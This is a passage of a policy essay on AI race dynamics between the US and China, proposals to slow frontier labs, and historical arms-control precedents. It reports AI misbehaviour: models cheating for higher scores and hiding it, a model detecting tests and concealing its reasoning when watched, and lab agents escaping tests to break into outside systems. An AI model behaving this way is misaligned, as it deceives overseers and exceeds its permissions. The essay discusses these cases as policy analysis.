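People who want a country to give up some of its lead usually want it to use the time for safety research. Stafford and colleagues point out that better safety methods make a given system less likely to cause a disaster, but also make states more willing to deploy it.

In one example, with enmity at 0.3, one state starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful system available to each state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither deploys it. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful systems at every stage. Cutting the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% therefore raises the total risk. Similarly, armies that have held back autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians might field them once the error rate fell by half, and the remaining errors would then happen in battle.

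Safety research can still help. Once a technology is safe enough that states would deploy it without further improvements, every improvement lowers the risk. Improvements are also more likely to help between bitter rivals, who are already less cautious. But a leader that published a half-finished alignment method might give its rival just enough confidence to deploy the technology.

### Letting the rival catch up

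*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the model closest to Amodei's pacing proposal. In it, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than AI development at full speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

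In what the economists call the pacing strategy, the follower always races. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they both advance only as fast as safety research does. Whether this works depends mainly on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, both firms race, and a promise to go slowly would not last.
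- If it is moderate, racing and pacing can both last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- If it is high, endless racing by both firms breaks down, because a leader gains by slowing for a time even if its rival never will.

In a worked example of the moderate case, a firm starts with a small lead. If it slows down while its rival keeps racing forever, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still race. The leader would pause if it expected its rival to slow down after catching up.

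Here the leader gives up its whole lead, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted it to pause and still be ahead at the end. What the leader gets in return depends on how the follower behaves afterwards, and many people in Washington would find it hard to accept relying on China in that way.

In the model, if AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime. Pausing is more attractive when the gap is small. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. Politicians who face an election in two years may lack that patience, but so may an autocrat who fears a coup.

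Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose full speed is twice the pace of safety research, and a firm can hide a new model for six months. By cheating for those six months, the firm would gain three months' worth of full-speed work before its rival could respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest outside evaluators who work inside the labs and report on unreleased models.

That seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous. But Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. In the newer model, each firm can punish a cheat by racing, but only if it sees the cheating. Frontier labs make decisions continually, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point. Its weakness is that safety research always moves at the same speed, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a pause partly so that developers can do more of it.

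### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating if two assumptions used to justify it are true. They take both assumptions from people such as Aschenbrenner. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear forces. The other is that governments understand this, behave rationally and put their own survival first.

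A long lead might not give a country time for safety, because a rival that understood the stakes might go to war to stop the project. The rival might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be very close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Their argument about control also starts from the military advantage. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. AI would have to improve very suddenly to give one country such an advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But control is hardest during sudden improvement, because methods that worked on last month's system may fail on this month's. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it for a coup, so an American victory could end democracy in the United States.

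Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view and rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

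They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and p + 1 from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than 1/9. With these payoffs, quite poor inspections would give it enough confidence to hold back. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be more than 1/2.

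Another of their examples shows why a country might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

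The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against people who want a lead for more modest reasons, such as better missile defence or cyber defence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that seeking a general technological advantage need not mean racing to superintelligence. The argument also depends on both governments believing in the danger. If Chinese leaders thought the risk of losing control was 1%, they might race while the Americans held back.

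*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with four outcomes. Both countries may pause, both may race, or they may face a trust dilemma. In the fourth outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win even with precautions, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This outcome matters most for the argument that a lead can be turned into safety, because the leader chooses safety and the world is still in danger.

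Their model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, a pause becomes more attractive as the perceived harm from losing control rises and the benefit of winning shrinks.

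### Rivals inside the leading country

Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. In the United States, several companies build frontier AI systems, and the government controls none of them directly. The leading lab may worry more about a competitor in the same city than about a foreign rival.

Suppose again that full precautions take a year, that China is seven months behind and that enmity towards it is 1. Suppose also that another American lab is one month behind, and that enmity between the two companies is only 0.3. By Armstrong's formula, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.58 if China were the only rival. The American competitor lowers that to 0.28 despite the weaker enmity, and doubling the lead over China would not raise it.

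American companies can use a national lead over China for safety only if they all slow down together, under a law or an agreement among themselves. If Washington refuses to regulate, much of that lead is useless for safety, however long it is.

Companies and governments also have different reasons to fear a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to hold back if those firms counted the harm to everyone else. A government ought to count that harm, but the person making the decision may not if he worries most about appearing weak on China.

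### Is the race partly a story?

Some scholars think talk of an AI race is itself harmful. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote a paper on the subject titled *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025).

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) looks at how companies and politicians use the race as an argument against regulation. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that America would lose to China without it, but the proposal failed.

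Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says this argument depends on three claims: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the extra speed improves security by more than the missing safeguards damage it. Abiri rejects all three. The evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Like the 2.7% figure from Arena, these percentages are a poor guide to how many months China is behind. The better estimates still show a lead of months, which is short enough to support Abiri's main point.

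Opponents of regulation can also argue that safety rules are too dangerous when China is close, and that they would waste America's lead when China is far behind. Someone who reasons this way will never give up any of a lead for safety, however long it is.

Race talk can make a government think that its lead is smaller, that defeat would be worse and that a little extra speed would decide the outcome. In the models, each of these beliefs leads the government to choose less safety, even if it is false. Race talk also encourages secrecy, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

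The obvious reply is that the rivalry is real, whatever people call it. The United States restricts China's access to chips, and China spends heavily on making its own. The PLA is buying AI to find American submarines. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues report the institute's argument that America stopping alone would give China "an enormous advantage". Abiri also accepts that AI creates real problems for national security.

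That reply is right about chips, weapons and money. It is less convincing about superintelligence, since Wu runs a company and we can't learn from his roadmap what Xi Jinping wants. A government that planned only for ordinary commercial and military competition might be surprised by a secret Chinese crash programme. But if it assumed such a programme existed, it might repeat the American mistake of the 1950s with a technology much harder to control than a missile in a silo.

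## How much time would slowing down buy, and would it be enough?

Anthropic will start the main training run for its next model at least six weeks later than planned, to improve its security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that this will postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days. The group estimates that a rule Amodei wants Congress to impose on all frontier labs would gain a few months. Amodei would like a year or two for alignment work, but Lifland thinks that work will take many years.

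### Five ways to slow down

The simplest way to slow down is to stop training new models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that the government could make companies spend all their compute on running existing models for customers. ChatGPT would keep working, but no compute would be left to train its successor. The group regards this as a stopgap because companies could generate training data in advance, and their engineers would go on finding more efficient ways to run models. Anthropic's delay is much milder because it postpones one training run while research continues.

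A cap on research compute would still let companies do some work on making models more capable. In the AI Futures Project's example, they would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for that work. Auditors inside the companies would check the split. The companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a friendly customer could do their research for them.

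Moving compute to safety research is a separate method, but it is hard to police because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to build a better model would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start by requiring about 5% of compute to go to safety research, and raise the share if this worked.

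A waiting period stops a developer from using a new model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, under which only models at least nine months old could do AI research. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to be loyal to it. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to slow research very little.

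Anthropic's version exempts work on alignment and security, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts. That is a fair complaint about a voluntary rule, though outside auditors could address some of it.

The last method is to finish a model but delay its public release. This gives testers more time and defenders a chance to fix the security holes the model finds. It does not slow the growth of capabilities, and it does little about the danger from unreleased models inside the company, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

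### How six weeks become three days

Lifland's estimates refer to two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project simulates progress towards each with and without a given rule, and reports the median difference.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
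|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland warns that the estimates are highly uncertain, with wide distributions. The figures for the longer period also rest on the generous assumption that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Congress would probably take longer, and Amodei would apply the rule only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

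The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. When the training run starts, it can use six more weeks of discoveries, so the finished model should be better than it would have been without the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even a week would be a small gain from a six-week delay.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The company starts using each model for research later, which delays the next model, and the lost time grows as AI does more of the research. A 14-day wait can therefore postpone the later milestone by four weeks. But a rule at one company delays only that company, and a competitor that doesn't wait could reach the milestone first.

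The time gained by slowing down can also be lost later. Suppose a lab stops training for six months while its chips accumulate and its researchers keep having ideas. When it resumes, it might progress at its old rate and stay six months behind where it would have been, or it might do one huge training run and catch up within weeks. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that limits on training compute lead to a burst of progress if they end suddenly and labs can largely catch up to where they would have been.

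Even a delay that later disappears provides six months for safety work. How useful those months are depends on which models are available to study, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pausing too early might add no time in the critical period, and might even shorten that period. The blogger prefers restrictions that governments can adjust, such as a compute cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

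The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about its own compute caps. A cap set at a fixed percentage adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group would most like to slow down later, when the risk is greater and AI can help more with alignment. Waiting periods do this better because they slow progress most when AI is doing most of the research.

There may be little time to choose. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the AI Futures Project, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below half. His reply suggests that the project thinks it is more likely than not. If the milestone were due in October 2027, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay it to about December.

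### Does less compute mean slower research?

Studies of past progress disagree about how much limiting compute would slow AI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms also takes compute. If compute growth halves, the time horizon also grows half as fast, so an improvement that would have taken one year takes two. They assume that AI cannot set off an explosion of progress through better software alone, but many advocates of pacing fear that it could.

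Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less optimistic about compute caps. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half could still have been developed under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. However, the final training run for a frontier model that used these methods would still need a great deal of compute. Barnett also found that the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive innovations doubles every year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time.

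If AI systems replace human researchers, compute may matter more. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard economic formula in which plenty of labour only partly makes up for a shortage of compute. With equal weights on the two, it is

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is compute and L is research labour, both relative to today, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. Forethought's example sets ρ at −0.2. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2⁵ × K, or 32 times today's pace if compute stays the same. A cap that cut research compute to a tenth would lower that ceiling to about three times today's pace. So the cap would still allow faster progress than now, but it would prevent the most extreme acceleration. The answer is very sensitive to ρ, which nobody has measured for a laboratory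 full of AI researchers.

### Could America match China's pace with less compute?

Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute, about 3.5 to one between leading labs, gives the US room to slow down. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that when both labs have equally good AI, 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed. This is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87), and a square-root rule gives the following trade-offs.

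| Research compute the American lab keeps | Compute compared with the Chinese lab | Speed compared with the Chinese lab | Compute freed for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 0% |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 29% | the same | the same | 71% |
| 10% | about a third | 0.6 times | 90% |

By this estimate, an American lab could move 71% of its research compute to safety, security or serving customers and still progress as fast as its Chinese rival. With twice the rival's compute, it would pull further ahead. In the last row, a severe cap slows the lab to 0.6 times its rival's speed. It then loses about 0.4 months of its lead every month, so a seven-month lead would last about 17 months.

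If American labs had been doing research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, they would have gained almost 11 months on China every year. Yet their total lead has averaged only seven months since 2023. The American compute advantage may have been smaller at first, and the leader has to solve harder problems. Parrack also expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. But Chinese copying has probably offset much of the American advantage, and the table leaves copying out.

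Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might combine the chips of all its labs while American companies keep competing. Parrack's figures suggest that the United States could cope with this. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine units. A lab with a quarter of the American total could match all of China's research compute with 22% of its own chips. If only one American lab did this, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other purposes, 17 times what China had left. If four labs each did it separately, the United States would have 7 units left, 14 times what China had left.

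The failure of export controls is a more serious problem, because the argument depends on America having more chips. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that selling advanced chips directly to China would cut the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. America would lose that advantage whether or not it slowed down, but if slowing down had already used up its lead in models, it would have nothing to fall back on.

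America might also misjudge the gap and let China pull ahead by accident. Parrack points out that with models of equal quality, America could still run about nine times as many copies, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. But if China's models were clearly better at hacking, nine weaker defenders might all miss the same flaw. The AI Futures Project says America could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, but America would have to notice in time, and a Chinese lab could keep its best model secret.

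Parrack adds that racing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to. A slower pace would also give labs time to protect their models from theft.

### Would China slow down too?

Chinese labs learn so much from American models that an American slowdown would probably slow them too. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides distillation, a follower can use already proven methods, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following gains China more than the 6.5 months estimated for distillation alone.

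In ChinaTalk's first scenario, America limits the resources its labs may use, such as compute or AI researchers. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so halving the compute shortens the lead by less than half. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, as ChinaTalk's figures imply, eight times gives about ten months. Chinese labs would also have weaker American models to copy.

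In the other scenario, American labs continue their research at full speed but delay releases. Suppose copying American models puts China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American labs hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese labs then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Both countries' public models arrive later, and the gap between them may hardly change. But the gap between the best model inside the American labs and the best Chinese one could grow. It could reach at most about 13 or 14 months, the lead ChinaTalk estimates America would have if China could not follow it at all.

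Release delays therefore give up the least of the lead over China, but they are the least effective way to prevent losing control of AI. They also limit access to the most capable AI to a few companies for longer. And they protect the lead only if spies cannot reach the unreleased models.

Waiting periods have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The AI Futures Project likes that the public would often get a model before its developer could use it for research, which gives society time to adapt. But a Chinese lab could spend the 90 days distilling an American model that its developer was not yet allowed to use for research. Holding back the release for the same period would avoid this, but the developer would lose some revenue and it would reduce the benefit to the public.

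If the AI Futures Project is right, all this gives America more time than its lead suggests. The project puts the lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted completely.

### What do ordinary safety rules cost?

Most existing safety laws do not require anyone to slow down. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly make large developers publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the testing might cost OpenAI $25 million, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at AI labs told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%, and a future round of rules might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage over China to 9.8-fold.

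At three and a quarter months of lead per doubling of compute, that would shorten America's lead by about three days. Selling China enough chips to cut America's compute advantage from ten to one to two to one would shorten it by seven or eight months. Alexander has a point that people who oppose safety rules because of China should worry far more about chip exports.

Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the direct cost of rules understates how much they slow companies down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but Krishnan argues that it slows the business by far more than 2.5%, because everyone else has to wait for its decisions. He adds that rules tend to accumulate and may put off the young researchers whom labs want to hire. He thinks a small loss of speed could be disastrous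 if AI is about to improve itself rapidly and China is close behind, but that the same rules would do little damage given a lasting tenfold advantage in compute.

Krishnan is right that friction differs from a one-time expense. Losing 10% of its compute would shorten America's lead once, by about two weeks, while research that ran 10% slower would lose more than a month of progress every year. But Krishnan doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down, and the example covers every kind of law, from privacy to employment. One reader also doubted Krishnan's point about hiring, having found that most strong AI researchers want their employers to take some care.

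Neither estimate accounts for the downsides of stopping. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes asking companies and countries to stop even if their rivals continue. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander's reasoning, which he summarises as a fear that stopping unilaterally would leave the people most worried about alignment with less influence if the race went on.

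### How much time does alignment need?

Lifland agrees with Amodei that slowing down would help, but thinks getting the risk very low would take "many years" rather than one or two, and probably an agreement with China. Neither can calculate how long it would take, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system or knows what is missing.

How much a lead can achieve depends heavily on which of them is right. The AI Futures Project thinks America could gain at most about a year by slowing down on its own. That would meet the lower end of Amodei's request, but only if America used up its whole lead. Qian found that people in Washington could not say how large a lead they would need before they were comfortable giving up any of it. If Lifland is right, no realistic American lead is long enough.

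A year could still be worth having. In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, moving at full speed from automated coding to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation cuts this risk to around 40% while America stays ahead of China. The group suggests each of three companies might then have a risk limit of 1% a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

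Three companies each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together produce a risk of about 42%, close to the group's target. But slowing down makes the dangerous period longer. If it lasted 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. The limit would have to become stricter as the slowdown went on, or the risk from the extra months would cancel out the safety they were supposed to provide.

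Amodei would use the time for "operational excellence" (running a lab without careless mistakes), alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Operational excellence is the most likely of the four to benefit from a few more months, because engineers already know how to isolate a test system or restrict a password. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that good operations and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence.

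The best evidence that a short delay could produce a lot of alignment research is an experiment, described by the Institute for Progress, in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. If that were typical, a year of delay might produce many years' worth of human research.

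The result may not be typical. The experiment had a score that the models could try to raise, while much of alignment concerns behaviour that is hard to score. The comparison group was also very small, with only two people. Lifland has accounted for the companies' plans to automate safety research and still doesn't expect a year or two to be enough.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives a reason for that pessimism. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. An extra year of the same training could therefore make a model look safer without making it safer. Christiano still thinks developers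 should probably slow down now, so that they have the security and the rules to slow down more sharply later.

Testing has a similar problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, and the testers could not say whether it was safe. Another three months of the same tests would not have settled the question. Researchers would have to use the time to invent tests that a model cannot recognise, and no one knows whether that would take three months or ten years.

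## Have governments and companies that held a lead spent it on safety?

A slowdown might give America as much as a year for safety work, but only if the people in charge are willing to use up their lead. Few people have ever faced that choice. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it used that time to build more. It later gave up biological weapons, which it thought it didn't need. In 2026 American AI companies delayed some of their work, mostly by weeks, to make it safer, while President Trump refused to slow the country's AI work.

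### Four years with the only bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. Late in 1944 Allied investigators found that the Germans were far from building a bomb, and one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. His colleagues kept working at full speed because the war with Japan was not over.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces what American officials did with their lead in nuclear weapons. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the country's wartime science, advised in September 1944 that others could catch up within four years. Their estimate was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. But most officials expected to stay ahead for much longer, and one war plan was based on the monopoly lasting until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the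 Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union had neither the industry nor the uranium.

A few American officials wanted to give up the bomb. In March 1946 a State Department committee published a plan written largely by consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist whose team had built the bomb at Los Alamos. A new United Nations agency would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread those plants across several countries so that no country would gain much if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

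President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch made the plan much tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly by atomic attack, with no Security Council veto to prevent it. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their secret research and their secret uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to keep negotiating.

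The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It would have required every country to destroy its atomic weapons within three months, when only the United States had any, and then left each country to punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions were enough to block the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was already determined to have a bomb, and by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed bombing targets in the Soviet Union.

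The United States offered to give up its lead on terms that it did not expect Stalin to accept, and it kept making bombs throughout the talks. It had 13 at the end of 1947, about 50 in 1948, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Restraint looked risky because the US Army had sent most of its soldiers home and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The atomic bomb was supposed to make up for that. Many officials also hoped that the monopoly on the bomb would give them leverage in diplomacy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, became more open to international control after finding that the monopoly gave him very little leverage.

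The other reason is that most officials were sure they would win an arms race, so they were not very worried about one. This is awkward for people who want a long democratic lead because they argue that a comfortable margin allows the leader to be careful, whereas in the 1940s it seems to have made the leader complacent.

That confidence had the benefit of making a preventive war less tempting. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and one listener recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing for the same. Officials who believed a Soviet bomb was many years away saw less need to hurry. They also had few bombs and little idea where the Soviet plants were, so restraint was not the only reason they didn't attack.

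The first Soviet atomic test ended American confidence in its lead. In October 1949 an advisory committee chaired by Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman approved the work anyway in January 1950, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The country had not slowed its weapons development while it held a monopoly, and it sped up after losing it. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that one major chance event could have changed the outcome. If Stalin had died in 1945, for example, his successors might have been easier to deal with.

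### Giving up germs and locking up warheads

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research. The American programme was among the most advanced in the world and had tested its agents over large areas of the Pacific. Nixon did not wait for a treaty or ask the Soviet Union for anything in return. The army had destroyed its stockpile by 1973.

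The US decision to renounce germ weapons is the best example of a leader giving up a military lead, but the country lost little by it. Germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. They are also within reach of poor countries, so the United States stood to gain if the world came to regard them as illegitimate. Most importantly, it had a better weapon in its nuclear arsenal, which Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire it would use against anyone who attacked America with germs.

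The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. The treaty had no inspections to check whether either side was complying.

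American security survived the Soviet cheating because it had never depended on biological weapons. This precedent offers little reassurance if superintelligence will decide everything, because there would be no better weapon to fall back on. It fits narrower uses of AI more closely. For instance, an army could give up fully autonomous weapons aimed at people if it had other ways to win.

Nuclear locks are an example of a safety measure that doesn't reduce a country's lead. In 1960 visiting members of Congress found allied pilots in Europe sitting in jets loaded with American nuclear bombs, with little more than an armed American nearby to stop an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons stationed there. These locks, called "permissive action links", prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. American officials described them in public,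 partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy them.

The locks did not shrink or weaken the arsenal, and they gave the president more control over it. Some officers still resisted them, fearing that the codes would not reach them in a war, and the navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Since a measure that left the arsenal at full strength met resistance, it is not surprising that a slowdown does too. The nearest equivalents in AI are stronger test environments and better protection against theft, which a company can adopt without falling far behind.

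### Where AI is different

Several of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between AI and nuclear weapons make restraint harder for AI. A country that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which it would gain little from better AI. AI accidents are also harder to picture, because the warnings rest on theory and on incidents that have so far hurt nobody, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

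Governments also owned nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build frontier AI with investors' money. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A president who slowed the industry would risk a good part of the country's savings as well as its military position.

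AI makes restraint easier in one respect. An AI company can wait six weeks, see what happens and then continue, whereas Truman's choice was close to all or nothing because a country either has a monopoly on the bomb or it doesn't.

### The companies ask for a brake

In June 2026, Anthropic began arguing for a way for AI developers to slow down together. It did not offer to stop alone. Quartz (2026) reported that the company thought a pause by one laboratory would only change who led the field. It wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

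The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down automated AI development, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause but did not want a pause.

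By then OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, and the company committed to two weeks without reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that its own models had entered outside systems during tests, and for several weeks it stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The engineers could not return to their old jobs until their teams met set security goals. By the start of September most of the training had resumed.

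A company that pauses work after an accident is not really spending a lead, and would probably do the same in third place. But Anthropic used the time to build real-time monitoring and stronger test environments, the kind of work that supporters of a slowdown want. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and thought that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

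### Amodei's plan and Trump's answer

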